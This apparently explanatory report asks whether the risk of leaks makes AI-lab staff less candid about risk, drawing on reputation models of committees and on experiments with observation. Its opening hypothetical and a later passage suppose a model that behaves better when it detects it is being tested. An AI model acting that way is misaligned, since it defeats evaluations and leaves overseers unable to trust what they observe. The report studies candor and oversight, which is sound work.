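# Does the Risk of Leaks Make People at AI Labs Less Candid About Risk?

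## What the question asks and how internal messages get out

Staff at AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems, argue internally about how dangerous those systems are. They raise doubts about a model before its release, write up things that went wrong, and disagree with managers over how much risk to accept. Much of this happens in writing, and some of it later reaches journalists, courts, officials or the public. Staff who know that may say less or say it differently, or they may carry on as before.

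A researcher testing a model due for release might notice after a week that, on some tasks, it seems to behave better when it can tell it is being tested. This could be noise. She could raise it in a company-wide Slack channel, where the people deciding on the release would see it and someone on another team might recognise the pattern. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, such a channel could have thousands of readers, since *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the headcount at more than 5,000. Any of them could copy the post to a reporter, and her question could become a headline about a deceptive model.

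Leaders face the same choice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel, and regularly speaks to an all-staff meeting for an hour, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Amodei calls the approach "unfiltered", but it works only as long as he is willing to be frank with an audience that large.

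### Terms

In this report, candor means saying what one believes about a risk or a decision, even when it is unwelcome, to people who can act on it. A researcher who tells her husband that a model worries her is being honest, but she is not being candid in this sense, because he can't hold back the release.

A leak is the unauthorised passing of internal information to outsiders, usually the press. Exposure is broader and covers any route by which internal words reach outsiders, including lawsuits and hacks in which no employee breaks a rule. Leak risk is the sender's own estimate of the chance that a message will leak. That estimate governs what she types, though it may be much too high or too low.

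A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from legitimate speech or action because they fear the consequences. The phrase comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the standard account to a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In that account, fear of punishment deters people from doing lawful things.

Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can speak up, disagree or admit error without being punished or humiliated. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) introduced it as a property of teams and measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behavior, which was associated with better performance. Psychological safety is different from getting along well, because a close-knit group can suppress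 disagreement, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper.

Edmondson defines psychological safety at the level of the team, but the risk of a leak comes mostly from people outside it. A researcher may trust her eight immediate colleagues completely and have no idea what the other 5,000 readers of a large channel will do with her message. So a lab could score well on a survey of psychological safety and still have staff who will not post in that channel.

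### Decisions that depend on candid talk

Release decisions depend on staff being candid about risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) cites an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to that report, in November 2026 some employees of the two companies feared that internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, while some researchers held that people would always be able to control them. No test score can settle that disagreement, so whoever decides has to hear it. Decisions about when to train also depend on candour. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI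 Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). Without an incident to point to, such a decision rests on someone's judgement that the safeguards are not yet good enough, and the people who work on them are best placed to judge. Incident investigations need people to admit what they did and what they noticed beforehand, and risk assessments need testers to admit what their tests missed. Anthropic has committed to adding safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds, and somebody has to judge whether a model has reached one. If a tester privately thinks the test was too easy and leaves that out, the written assessment will sound more confident than the people behind it are.

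### Routes out of the company

Internal words reach outsiders by at least six routes. They differ in who controls them and in how long after the writing they strike.

| Route | Who controls it | Time from writing to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Press leak | Any single reader of the message | Minutes to months, longer if the reader has left the company |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | The opposing party, with a court behind it | Often years |
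| Hack | The intruder | Unpredictable; old and new messages go together |
| Report to a regulator | An employee, or the company where the law demands a report | Days to years |
| Resignation statement or memoir | The person who leaves | At departure, or years later |
| Sharing with outside evaluators | The company, which sets the terms of access | Usually days to months, while the review runs |

Whether a post leaks to the press depends more on how many people read it than on the character of any one reader. Suppose each reader independently has a one in 10,000 chance of passing on a post. With eight readers, the chance of a leak is below one in a thousand. With 5,000 readers, it is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. The one in 10,000 figure is invented and real readers don't act independently, but the example shows how someone can trust nearly all her colleagues and still expect a post to get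 out. Readers are also more likely to pass on a newsworthy post, so the frankest messages are the most likely to leak.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which a party must hand over relevant internal documents, so messages can get out without anyone leaking them. The documents go first to the other side's lawyers, often under a confidentiality order, and become public if a party files them as exhibits or reads them out at trial. Moving a conversation from a large channel to direct messages offers little protection, because a court can demand both. Deleting messages is not a general solution either, because American law requires a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The person writing a message usually cannot foresee the lawsuit and may not be able to name the parties to it.

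A hacker may take an entire archive, relevant or not. A regulator may receive a single complaint and keep it confidential, in which case the words leave the company without reaching the public. Such a complaint is a much smaller exposure than a hack for an employee who mainly worries about the press, but it may be the larger one for an executive who mainly worries about enforcement.

People who leave a lab remember what they heard there, and they may speak publicly months or years later. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026 and by November was speaking at a protest outside the company's headquarters, as Nolan recounts. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), published in October 2026, describes conversations from between October 2022 and May 2023, more than three years earlier. They include a co-founder's private remarks to Vendrov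 about contacts in Washington. Vendrov had written down very little at the time and gives the gist of what people said. The conversations were never on a company server, and nobody can check his account against a record.

Sharing with outside evaluators is the only route that the company itself opens. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, for an independent audit of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The audience is small and expert, and the staff involved know about it. OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside safety auditors within the organisation. If those auditors could read internal channels, they could see messages almost as soon as they were written, and staff would be writing for an outsider from the first draft.

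### Silence, softer wording and channel shift

Suppose the researcher's honest view is: "I think this model behaves well partly because it knows we are watching, and I would not release it until we have checked." The risk of exposure could make the researcher less candid about this view in several ways.

She might stay silent and not send it. The release team would then go ahead without knowing that anyone had a doubt.

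She might send something milder, such as "some of the evaluation results could benefit from further analysis". The number of safety messages would not change, but a reader could no longer tell that she would hold back the release. Penney argues that chilling effects take this form more often than outright self-censorship, because people unsure of their situation follow the local norm, and the result is "more socially conforming speech or conduct". *The Conforming Effect* (2015) likewise draws on social psychology to argue that surveillance affects more than whether people speak. Both works are about law and surveillance, so applying them to a workplace chat channel is an analogy.

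Milder wording sometimes gives the reader more information, as when someone writes "seen in two of nine runs, could be noise" instead of "this model is lying to us." It is a problem only if it would keep someone with the power to act from understanding what the writer believes.

Or she might phone the head of the release team and say all of it. This is channel shift, which means moving a candid exchange from a recorded or widely read place to a call, a small group or a disappearing message. She has still been candid by the definition above, since she told someone who can act, and she may have been blunter than she would have been in a post. But the organisation still loses a lot. The colleague on another team who saw the same pattern last month never hears about her concern, so nobody connects the two weak signals. If the head of release forgets the call, disagrees or changes jobs, a successor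 will find no record of it. If the model later causes harm, investigators cannot establish who knew what, or when. Everyone else reading the original channel sees no doubts and may conclude that nobody has any.

The organisation loses a record if she would otherwise have written a post, but it gains from the call if she would otherwise have said nothing.

### Exposure and the fear of anti-leak measures

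Two causes could produce any of these outcomes, and accounts of the problem often fail to distinguish them. One is the prospect of exposure. The researcher may dread seeing her half-formed doubt in a newspaper, fear that it will hurt the company in court, or expect rivals and politicians to misuse it. The other is what her employer does to prevent and punish leaks, such as investigations, monitoring, restricted access and dismissals. She may worry that a frank post will mark her as a likely leaker if the same doubt later appears in the press, no matter who leaked it. When three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote that colleagues were "afraid to speak", they blamed the dismissals and the way the company talked about them, not journalists.

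The distinction matters because the two causes call for opposite remedies. If people hold back because they fear exposure, stricter control of information could make them more candid, since they could trust the channel again, but it would make the problem worse if the controls themselves are silencing them. Both causes can be present at one lab at the same time, and they are hard to tell apart by observation because a leak tends to prompt an investigation. When a channel goes quiet the week after a leak, the leak, the investigation or both could be the reason.

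Employees' fear of their bosses complicates this further. People kept unwelcome views to themselves at work long before anyone could forward a chat message, and some at any lab would still do so if leaks were impossible and nobody policed them.

### What leaked messages can and cannot prove

The most vivid evidence about candor at AI labs comes from leaked messages, and it is badly skewed. A leaked candid message proves that at least one person was candid in writing, but we can't tell from it how many others kept quiet, because unwritten messages can't leak. Journalists also have good reason to publish striking messages over bland ones, so published messages tend to be frank even where frankness is rare.

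Suppose 100 employees at a lab have serious doubts about a release. In a year when they think leaks are unlikely, 60 of them post their doubts internally. In a year when they expect leaks, only 20 do. If one post reaches the press each year, outsiders see one frank message in both years and can't tell from it that the number of employees posting their doubts fell by two thirds.

Anonymous interviews have a similar weakness. The Axios report that Wright summarises is good evidence that staff were arguing about unreleased models in late 2026, but its sources were people willing to talk to a reporter. They may also be more outspoken than their colleagues inside the company, or they may have gone to a reporter because they had stopped speaking up internally. An archive with no recorded doubts also doesn't prove that staff were afraid to write them down. They may have had none, or may have raised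 them over the phone.

Legal scholars encountered this problem well before AI labs did. Protections for speech rest partly on what Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015) call a "supposition" that people would otherwise censor themselves. *The Conforming Effect* describes courts and legislatures as divided over whether and how much surveillance chills speech. Settling the matter requires comparing people who believe outsiders may read their words with similar people who believe no outsider will.

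## What theory predicts when speakers may be overheard

Someone deciding whether to raise a concern weighs what she might achieve against what it might cost her. Let v be the value to her of raising it, such as the chance of stopping a bad release, or just a clear conscience. Let k be the cost inside the firm, such as an annoyed manager or a name for being difficult. Let q be the chance that outsiders see her words, and d the net cost to her if they do. She speaks when

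v > k + q·d

If each of n readers leaks independently with chance r, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − r)^n, so

q = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The numbers in this example are invented. If r is 0.1%, ten times as high as in the earlier example of a 5,000-reader channel, then q is about 2% for 20 readers, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. If v = 10, k = 4 and d = 20, she speaks only if q is below (10 − 4)/20, or 30%, which means at most about 356 readers.

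Leaks don't always matter. If k were 11, she would keep quiet even in a channel that could never leak.

### Checking, softening or phoning instead

Besides posting frankly or staying silent, she has three other options. She could spend a day checking her result before posting it. The effort and delay would subtract 3 from the value of posting, but d would fall to 5 because a well-supported claim is less embarrassing in print. She could post a mild version, which is worth only 6 to her because readers may miss the point, with d at 2. Or she could phone the head of the release team, which is worth 8 because nobody else hears. The table shows the expected net value of each option to her, with k at 4 throughout and silence worth zero.

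| Option | 20 readers | 100 readers | 300 readers | 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank post now | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | −6.6 |
| Check first, then post | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Mild post | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Phone call to one person | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With 300 readers, a frank post is still better for her than silence, but a phone call is better than either. She prefers the phone once the channel has 106 readers, while a frank post stays better than silence up to 356. So as the readership grows, we should expect speakers to switch to the phone well before they go silent, and an observer who could see only the channel would mistake the switch for silence.

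If she has nobody suitable to phone, she posts frankly to up to 223 readers, checks first if there are between 223 and 405, and posts the mild version to larger audiences. The middle range is a small example of the discipline effect, in which people prepare better and argue more carefully when observed. A moderate leak risk therefore improves her post, while a high one leads her to soften it. The downside of checking is also greater than 3 when a decision is imminent, because a well-supported doubt is worth very little if it arrives the day after a release.

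Anti-leak measures can change every term that counts against posting. Suppose an investigation halves r to 0.05%. With 300 readers, q falls from 26% to 14%, which lowers her expected loss from a leak by 2.4. But the investigation may also make her nervous about posting anything critical, which raises k. If k rises by more than 2.4, she is less willing to post than before. If investigators question whoever wrote the leaked words, d rises too. The algebra alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

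### Speakers who gain from exposure

For some people d is negative. A dissenter may want the public to know that she objected, may expect outside pressure to succeed where internal argument failed, or may think that publicity will protect her from dismissal. If v = 3, k = 4 and d = −5, she stays silent in a channel that never leaks, because 3 is less than 4. She speaks once q exceeds 20%, which takes 224 readers at r = 0.1%. Leak risk makes her more willing to speak, so she prefers a large audience to a small one.

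Her warning may be sincere. But if cautious people stop posting in a channel and people like her start, it could contain as many warnings as before, from a quite different set of people.

### Leaks are not independent

The formula for q assumes that readers decide independently whether to leak, but a single event can make many of them more likely to do so at once. Suppose that nine posts in ten have no chance of being leaked. The tenth is written after a dismissal or a public quarrel has angered the staff, and each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it. Each reader's average chance of leaking a post is still 0.1%. With 20 readers, q barely changes, from 2.0% to 1.8%. With 1,000 readers, it falls from 63% to about 10%, and the woman in the first example would post to all of them. Anyone who combines small individual risks as if they were independent may therefore overestimate the danger of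 a large channel.

She may also be able to tell a calm week from an angry one. In that case she posts freely for most of the year and says nothing in the angry week, when q is close to 100% and the company may most need to hear from her.

Other departures from independence make large channels riskier. One reader who forwards everything makes q equal to 1 whatever the rest do, and a larger channel is more likely to include such a reader. Small groups also have a lower r, because a leaker among 20 readers is easier to trace than one among 1,000. The formula is most useful for showing that risk rises with audience size and then levels off, and its exact thresholds deserve little trust.

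### Experts who want to look able

So far d has been an arbitrary number. Economists have a detailed account of the part of d that comes from what observers conclude about a speaker's ability. They use the term "career concerns" for people's motive to care what others think of their expertise, whether because better jobs depend on it or because they like to be thought expert.

Career concerns can improve people's work. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, derives this "discipline effect" from a 1999 model by the economist Bengt Holmström. In that model, observers estimate a worker's ability from her output, and she works harder to raise their estimate. Her incentive depends on the weight they give to new output, s/(h + s), where h is how much they already know about her and s is how clearly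 they can see what she produces. Suppose a newcomer has h = 1 and a veteran has h = 9 (these numbers are also invented). If s rises from 1 to 3, the weight rises from 50% to 75% for the newcomer and from 10% to 25% for the veteran. Both have more reason to prepare, and the newcomer's incentive grows more.

Being observed encourages people to prepare well only if the observers can tell good preparation from bad. Fellow researchers reading a leaked evaluation might be able to, but most newspaper readers could not, so the prospect of a press leak should encourage good preparation less than a review by outside experts would.

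The same motive produces the conformity effect, in which being observed makes people avoid dissenting from the expected view. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert and an observer, neither of whom knows whether the expert is good or bad. The expert gets a private signal about the state of the world, chooses an action, and cares only about convincing the observer that she is good. Prat compares an observer who sees only whether the action turned out right with one who also sees the action.

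Prat's worked example is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to an evaluator who must either flag an AI model as dangerous or clear it. Half of all models are dangerous and half of all evaluators are good. A good evaluator's signal is always right about a dangerous model but right only half the time about a safe one. A bad evaluator's signal is right half the time about either kind. A "dangerous" signal therefore raises the chance that the evaluator is good from 1/2 to 3/5, while a "safe" signal lowers it to 1/3.

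Now suppose evaluators report honestly and the observer sees both the report and the truth. The observer's belief that an evaluator is good would be:

- 2/3 if she flagged a dangerous model
- 1/2 if she flagged a safe one
- 0 if she cleared a dangerous one
- 1/2 if she cleared a safe one

Flagging never makes an evaluator look worse than clearing does, and sometimes makes her look much better, so she flags the model even when her signal is "safe", and honest reporting breaks down. In the outcomes that remain, every evaluator gives the same answer whatever her signal, she is right half the time, and the observer learns nothing about who is good. If the observer instead sees only whether the evaluator was right, the observer's probability that she is good is 3/5 if she was right and 2/5 if she was wrong. She then does best by following her signal, and she is right 5/8 of the time.

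People conform to whatever an able person is expected to say, which can be a warning, as it is for an evaluator who flags everything. Exposure could therefore lead speakers to exaggerate their warnings if outside readers think serious researchers are worried about AI, or to offer reassurance if those readers think serious researchers are calm.

In Prat's model, letting the observer see the action isn't always harmful. If good evaluators also recognised safe models at least three quarters of the time, honest reporting would survive, and the observer would learn more about who was able. The result depends on whether one answer is much stronger evidence of ability than the other, and on whether the observer can see how things turned out. Prat writes that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." An evaluator who gives the fashionable answer against her own signal will probably be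 wrong, but this doesn't hurt her if nobody finds out.

Leaks tend to fall on the harmful side of this condition, because they usually expose a judgement long before anyone can check it. If a company holds back a model because of a warning, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was right. Prat notes that the thirty-odd countries with open-government laws all permit some secrecy while a decision is in progress, and that Sweden lets citizens see the papers only after officials have carried the decision out. The US Supreme Court reached the same view in 1974, writing that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

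### Committees

Most risk decisions involve several people, and outsiders can learn something from their disagreement. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, start with two members deciding whether to go ahead with a project that looks slightly unattractive at the outset. Each privately assesses the project. A competent member's assessment is always right, an incompetent member's is no better than a coin toss, and neither member knows whether she is competent. Outsiders see the decision but not whether it was a good one.

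In Visser and Swank's model, two competent members always agree, so open disagreement proves that at least one is incompetent. Once the decision is made, both gain from presenting a "united front" and claiming that they agreed all along.

Concern for reputation can also distort the committee's decision. Ideally the committee approves a project only when both readings are favourable, so approval suggests that the members agreed, while they may have been split over a refusal. If each member has an even chance of being competent, Visser and Swank's formulas imply that outsiders will put that chance at 60% after an approval and about 45% after a refusal. Members who care enough about that gap will sometimes approve a project on mixed readings. When colleagues can't verify each other's claims, the member who cares most about reputation has the strongest incentive to exaggerate the good news.

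A lab that launches a model only if all its reviewers agree has roughly this structure. But if the default were to launch, stopping would be the sign of agreement, and concern for reputation would push reviewers towards stopping. Visser and Swank also concede that a member who wants to look like an independent thinker has less reason to join the others in appearing united, and could gain if a disagreement were exposed.

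The audience in these models can be the speaker's own colleagues. Visser and Swank cite the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who kept quiet in White House meetings about his objections to the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion because he feared that a college professor would seem presumptuous, a fear that did not depend on a leak. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) later modelled members' reputation among their peers. Concern for reputation can therefore raise k as well as d, and people who seem to be silent for fear of the press may instead fear their colleagues' judgment.

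Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, finds conditions in which secrecy discourages dissent. Her committee members also want to look able, but when votes are secret, outsiders can judge them only by the group's decision. She shows that members then vote more often for the outcome the voting rule already favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they otherwise would. When outsiders can see each vote, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms. A lab that required a supermajority to stop a launch might likewise get more votes to stop if outsiders could see how each member voted. Levy adds that secrecy combined with the right voting rule can still produce better decisions than openness.

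These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models make different assumptions about whether experts know their own ability. In Prat's model and in Visser and Swank's, they don't. Prat's expert gives the expected answer because it is safer. Visser and Swank's committee members hide their disagreements, although concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive to them. Levy's committee members do know their own ability, and Hansen and colleagues summarise her result as more frequent contrarian behaviour when proceedings are open. Few people have a long record of correct judgements about the dangers of new AI systems, which suggests that many lab staff are unsure of their ability and will tend to conform. Some are very sure of themselves, and the risk of exposure might make them overstate their disagreement.

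### Being taken for an opponent

An expert may also worry about whose side people think she is on. In models of this kind, such as one the political scientist David Stasavage published in 2007, the speaker wants her audience to believe that she shares its aims. According to the summary in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), if she cares about this strongly enough, her words stop conveying what she knows.

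Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of staff support a project and warn only when they see a fault, which happens one time in ten. The other 20% want the project stopped and always warn. Of every 100 people asked, 20 opponents and 8 supporters give a warning, so a listener should think there is a 71% chance that a given warning comes from an opponent. Supporters who have seen a real fault know this. If they mind being taken for opponents enough to stay silent, only opponents warn, and listeners learn nothing from a warning about whether the project has a fault.

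Leaks add outside critics to a researcher's audience. Her manager may take a warning as a sign of disloyalty, while the critics may take reassurance as a sign that she puts the company before the public. If she thinks the danger is moderate, she could disappoint both, so vague wording would be her safest choice.

Suspicion of bias can also do some good. In a model by Iaryczower and colleagues, committee members differ in their policy preferences, and some suppress their bias to look competent and unbiased. An executive with a stake in an early launch might likewise argue more fairly if outsiders could read the argument. Using Federal Reserve data, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that this benefit outweighed the distortions, so openness improved decisions.

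All these models fit published votes and transcripts better than they fit leaks. A transcript is certain to appear, with the speaker's name and her colleagues' replies, whereas a leak may never happen and may consist of a single message with no name on it. If the writer isn't named, her reputation for ability is fairly safe, though her employer may still be embarrassed and try to identify her. If the replies are missing, a tentative remark that a colleague soon corrected can look like a settled view. The risk of leaks should therefore discourage people most from voicing half-formed doubts, and its effect should depend heavily on whether they expect to be named.

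### Predictions that evidence could check

- Leaders against junior staff. Career concerns are strongest for people whom observers know least, so Hansen and colleagues expect both discipline and conformity to be stronger among the less experienced. The cost of a press leak points the other way, because a chief executive's remark is more newsworthy and does more damage. If leaders become guarded before junior staff do, the likelier cause is fear of the press or the courts.

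- Large against small audiences. The same person should be franker in a small channel than in a large one on the same subject, and the gap should widen when leak risk rises. A test has to follow individuals, since large and small channels attract different people. Dissenters who want publicity should show the reverse pattern.

- Written against spoken. Exposure should reduce candor in writing more than in speech, because a reader can forward a message word for word and a court can demand it. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee forced to publish transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view. If candor falls just as much in private conversations with managers, the cause is more likely to be k, since the boss hears those too.

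- Admissions of fault against warnings. Someone who warns of a danger may get credit later if she was right. Someone who admits a mistake gives observers direct evidence against her, and may give a plaintiff some too. Admissions should therefore fall more than warnings as exposure rises, and very few people will have a negative d for them.

- Messages written with outside readers in mind. As exposure becomes likelier, more internal messages should make sense to a stranger, with context that colleagues don't need and claims that the author could defend in print. Some will be there to reassure, and others will be polished dissents whose authors hope for publication. Rough questions and guesses should become rarer. A lab could then produce more eloquent memos about risk while its staff told each other less.

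## Controlled experiments on observation and openness

People who speak up in large channels differ from people who don't, so we can't learn the effect of observation by comparing them. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who is observed. Researchers have run such experiments with student committees, factory lines, people taking selfies and people reading a Facebook post. None of the participants worked at an AI lab, but the experiments test some of the predictions above.

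### Committees that an evaluator can watch

The experiment in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) is the closest match to the reputation models. In it, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and one observer, and the groups changed every round. A coin toss selected a blue or red jar, and the voters had to work out which. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant getting a ball that always matched the jar. Otherwise she got a ball drawn from the jar itself, which matched only 55% of the time.

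The voters told each other the color of their ball, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted red, so blue was the default. The observer then learned the true color and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. Each voter's pay depended only on that estimate, not on whether the group decided correctly. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer could see. In the secret version she saw only the group's decision. In another version she also saw each vote, and in a third she could read the messages and follow the chat live.

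| | Secret | Votes visible | Votes and chat visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, all rounds | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Voters who told their partner how well informed they were | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| Share of "I am well informed" claims that were false | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |

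The biggest change was in how many voters admitted to being poorly informed. Roughly three quarters of voters were poorly informed, and the published percentages imply that about 68% of all voters told their partner so in the secret chat, compared with about 10% when the observer could read the chat. Voters remained fairly honest about the color of the ball. Even with everything visible, only 8% of poorly informed voters lied about it and another 11% kept it to themselves.

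So the voters mostly shared their evidence but hid how weak it was. A researcher at an AI lab might do the same by posting a worrying test result without mentioning that she doesn't trust the test. The voters' behavior fits the prediction that exposure suppresses admissions more than it suppresses warnings, although admitting ignorance is easier than admitting a mistake.

Poorly informed voters made worse choices when they tried to hide how little they knew. When such a voter held a blue ball and her partner claimed to be well informed and to hold a red one, she always switched to red in the secret version of the experiment. When everything was visible, she switched only 47% of the time. She had good reason to doubt her partner, since half of such claims were false, but switching could also lower her own rating. On a 100-point scale, observers rated voters who announced the wrong color and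 then voted correctly about 21 points lower than voters who were right all along.

The overall rise in errors, from 27% to 33%, is small compared with its uncertainty, since each figure has a standard error of about three points. The evidence that openness affected red and blue decisions differently is much stronger. A red decision needed two votes, and voters who wouldn't change their minds rarely agreed on red. If red stands for releasing a model and blue for holding it back, openness cut wrongful releases from 28% to 16% and raised wrongful delays from 26% to 51%. A lab that fears a bad release far more than a needless delay might welcome that change. If the lab instead required unanimity to stop a release, the same stubbornness would presumably let more bad releases through.

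When votes were visible but the chat was private, 19% of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the color of their ball. Fehrler and Hughes's model had predicted that voters would talk honestly in this version and decide as well as under full secrecy. Voters lost nothing by lying, because observers rated them on their own votes and ignored the group's result. Private discussion may therefore not be enough to ensure candor if outsiders can still rank participants by their verdicts. But reviewers who care whether a model is safe have much less reason to mislead each other than students who earned nothing for a right answer.

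The students were also more honest than the theory predicted. When everything was visible, 75% of claims to be well informed should have been false, which would have made such claims worthless. Only 51% were false, and the few students who admitted to being poorly informed lowered their own ratings by doing so. Fehrler and Hughes reached the same overall conclusion in their 2018 article, that transparency harmed the pooling of information in both discussion and voting.

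### Observation by managers

The observer in Zurich could only rate people, but at work the person watching may also be able to give orders or assign blame. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied this at a Chinese mobile phone factory with 14,000 staff, where managers had a clear view across the floor. Three students worked on the assembly lines for a month without telling their co-workers that they were researchers. The co-workers taught them faster ways to do each task, and to switch back to the official method whenever a manager or customer came into view. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and operators said that explaining an improvement to management took too much effort and could get them into trouble.

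Ten months later Bernstein returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but an operator remarked that workers would get more done with curtains all the way round, so he tried that instead. He randomly chose two of about 16 lines. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four line-shifts worked behind curtains for five months while 28 carried on in the open. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output on the others fell from 219 to 218, a relative gain of about 12% for the curtained lines. After allowing for lasting differences between lines, Bernstein estimated a smaller gain of roughly 7 to 8%. The night shift improved even though its workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, so the gain probably didn't come from feeling singled out for an experiment.

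Behind the curtain, workers shared more with each other, and their lines became the noisiest in the plant. Two new undercover students counted 16 innovations operators tried in the first week. Operators learned their neighbors' jobs. They also copied down English error messages they couldn't read, and a line supervisor got a friendly engineering manager to translate them.

But the workers stayed guarded with management. They moved the board showing hourly output to the outside of the curtain and kept adjusting its figures so that every target seemed to be met on time, while screens inside showed the real numbers. Analysts took about a month to notice the higher output, and then many people went in to see what had changed. So the curtain made workers more candid with colleagues who could use an idea, but much less so with managers. Similarly, a safety team with a private channel could have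 excellent discussions that never reach the people deciding on a release. The factory could tolerate false figures on the board because its computers counted the finished devices separately, but a lab has no automatic way to detect doubts that its staff keep to themselves.

Bernstein measured output, so the evidence on sharing comes from the undercover students' notes and from interviews. Operators attributed the gain about equally to quick fixes, trying out new ideas, and losing less time to interruptions and hiding. The last reason has little to do with candor. He also couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because the busy season was under way, and the factory reorganised most of the lines soon afterwards.

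The operators were hiding from their own bosses. In the earlier model's terms, the curtain lowered k, which is what a person loses by speaking inside the firm, and did not change the chance that a newspaper would quote anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about monitoring, which is one of the anti-leak measures, than about leaks. If a lab responds to a leak by watching its staff more closely, they could start to behave like the operators on the uncurtained lines.

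Being watched at work can also help. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* cites research linking monitoring to better performance, more knowledge sharing and more learning. One of the performance studies, Mas and Moretti (2009), found that supermarket checkout workers became more productive when they were in direct sight of faster colleagues. This looks like the discipline effect under good conditions, since anyone nearby can see how fast a cashier is working. But scanning groceries faster doesn't require telling people something they don't want to hear, as candor about risk can.

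### Sharing that disappears

If observation makes people guarded, they should be less guarded when told that what they share will be deleted. Hofstetter, Rüppell and John (2017) tested this with selfies in *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions*. On a university campus, research assistants asked 296 people to take a selfie for display on public screens and a Facebook page, and told some of them that it would be taken down after an hour. Among the people promised deletion, 70% agreed, compared with 58% of the others. When refusals are counted as no disclosure, 52% of the people promised deletion took an "uninhibited" selfie, compared with 15% of the others. Most of the uninhibited selfies showed a hand gesture, and some showed a silly face.

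The assistants alternated between two scripts and knew which they were using, so they may have been more persuasive with one than the other. An online experiment with 428 Americans avoided that problem. The gap was smaller, 45% versus 30%, and participants who were promised deletion reported less concern about their privacy.

Other people then rated the sharers' judgment without knowing what each sharer had been promised. They gave lower ratings to those who had expected deletion, 3.0 versus 3.9 on a five-point scale on campus and 3.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale online. Among 339 students, an uninhibited photograph lowered the sharer's rating from about 4.5 to 3.7 out of seven, and it made no difference whether viewers thought the photograph was temporary or permanent. In another experiment, the bad impression had faded somewhat after two days but remained. Senders seem to overestimate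 how much it helps to use a disappearing photograph. When 200 people imagined sending or receiving a risqué selfie, 54% of the senders thought that a disappearing-photo app would make a better impression, but only 31% of the recipients agreed.

Disappearing messages could therefore make exposure less likely but more damaging. A researcher who trusts the deletion setting may write something rash. If a colleague takes a screenshot, strangers will probably judge her words as if she had meant them for the record. Raters on the campus also thought the temporary selfies were more likely to go viral.

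Hofstetter and colleagues tested only photographs, though they expected text to work the same way. People's willingness to pull a face at a camera is also a poor proxy for their willingness to tell a manager that a safety test failed. Staff who thought no record would be kept might make more jokes and insults without sharing any more information about risk.

### Reminders of surveillance

Experiments on surveillance are closer to the question because they deal with opinions, but they mostly measure what people say they would do. In January 2015, 255 American adults took an online survey about US airstrikes against the Islamic State. Of these, 121 were randomly assigned to read three times that the National Security Agency monitors individual citizens' online activity. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about the airstrikes and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to comment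 on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own. They also said what they thought of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought.

The reminder had no detectable effect on its own, and it didn't make people with minority views more reluctant than they already were. A conformity effect appeared only when the analysis included whether participants considered government surveillance justified. People who had read the reminder and considered the surveillance justified were less willing to speak when they believed that most Americans disagreed with them.

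This is weak evidence of cause. The study randomly assigned who saw the reminder but not who approved of surveillance, and it measured approval only after the reminder had appeared. Dividing 255 people by three variables at once also leaves few in each group. The people who conformed were those who accepted the monitoring. If that pattern is real, staff who sincerely support a leak investigation might be among those who start softening their messages.

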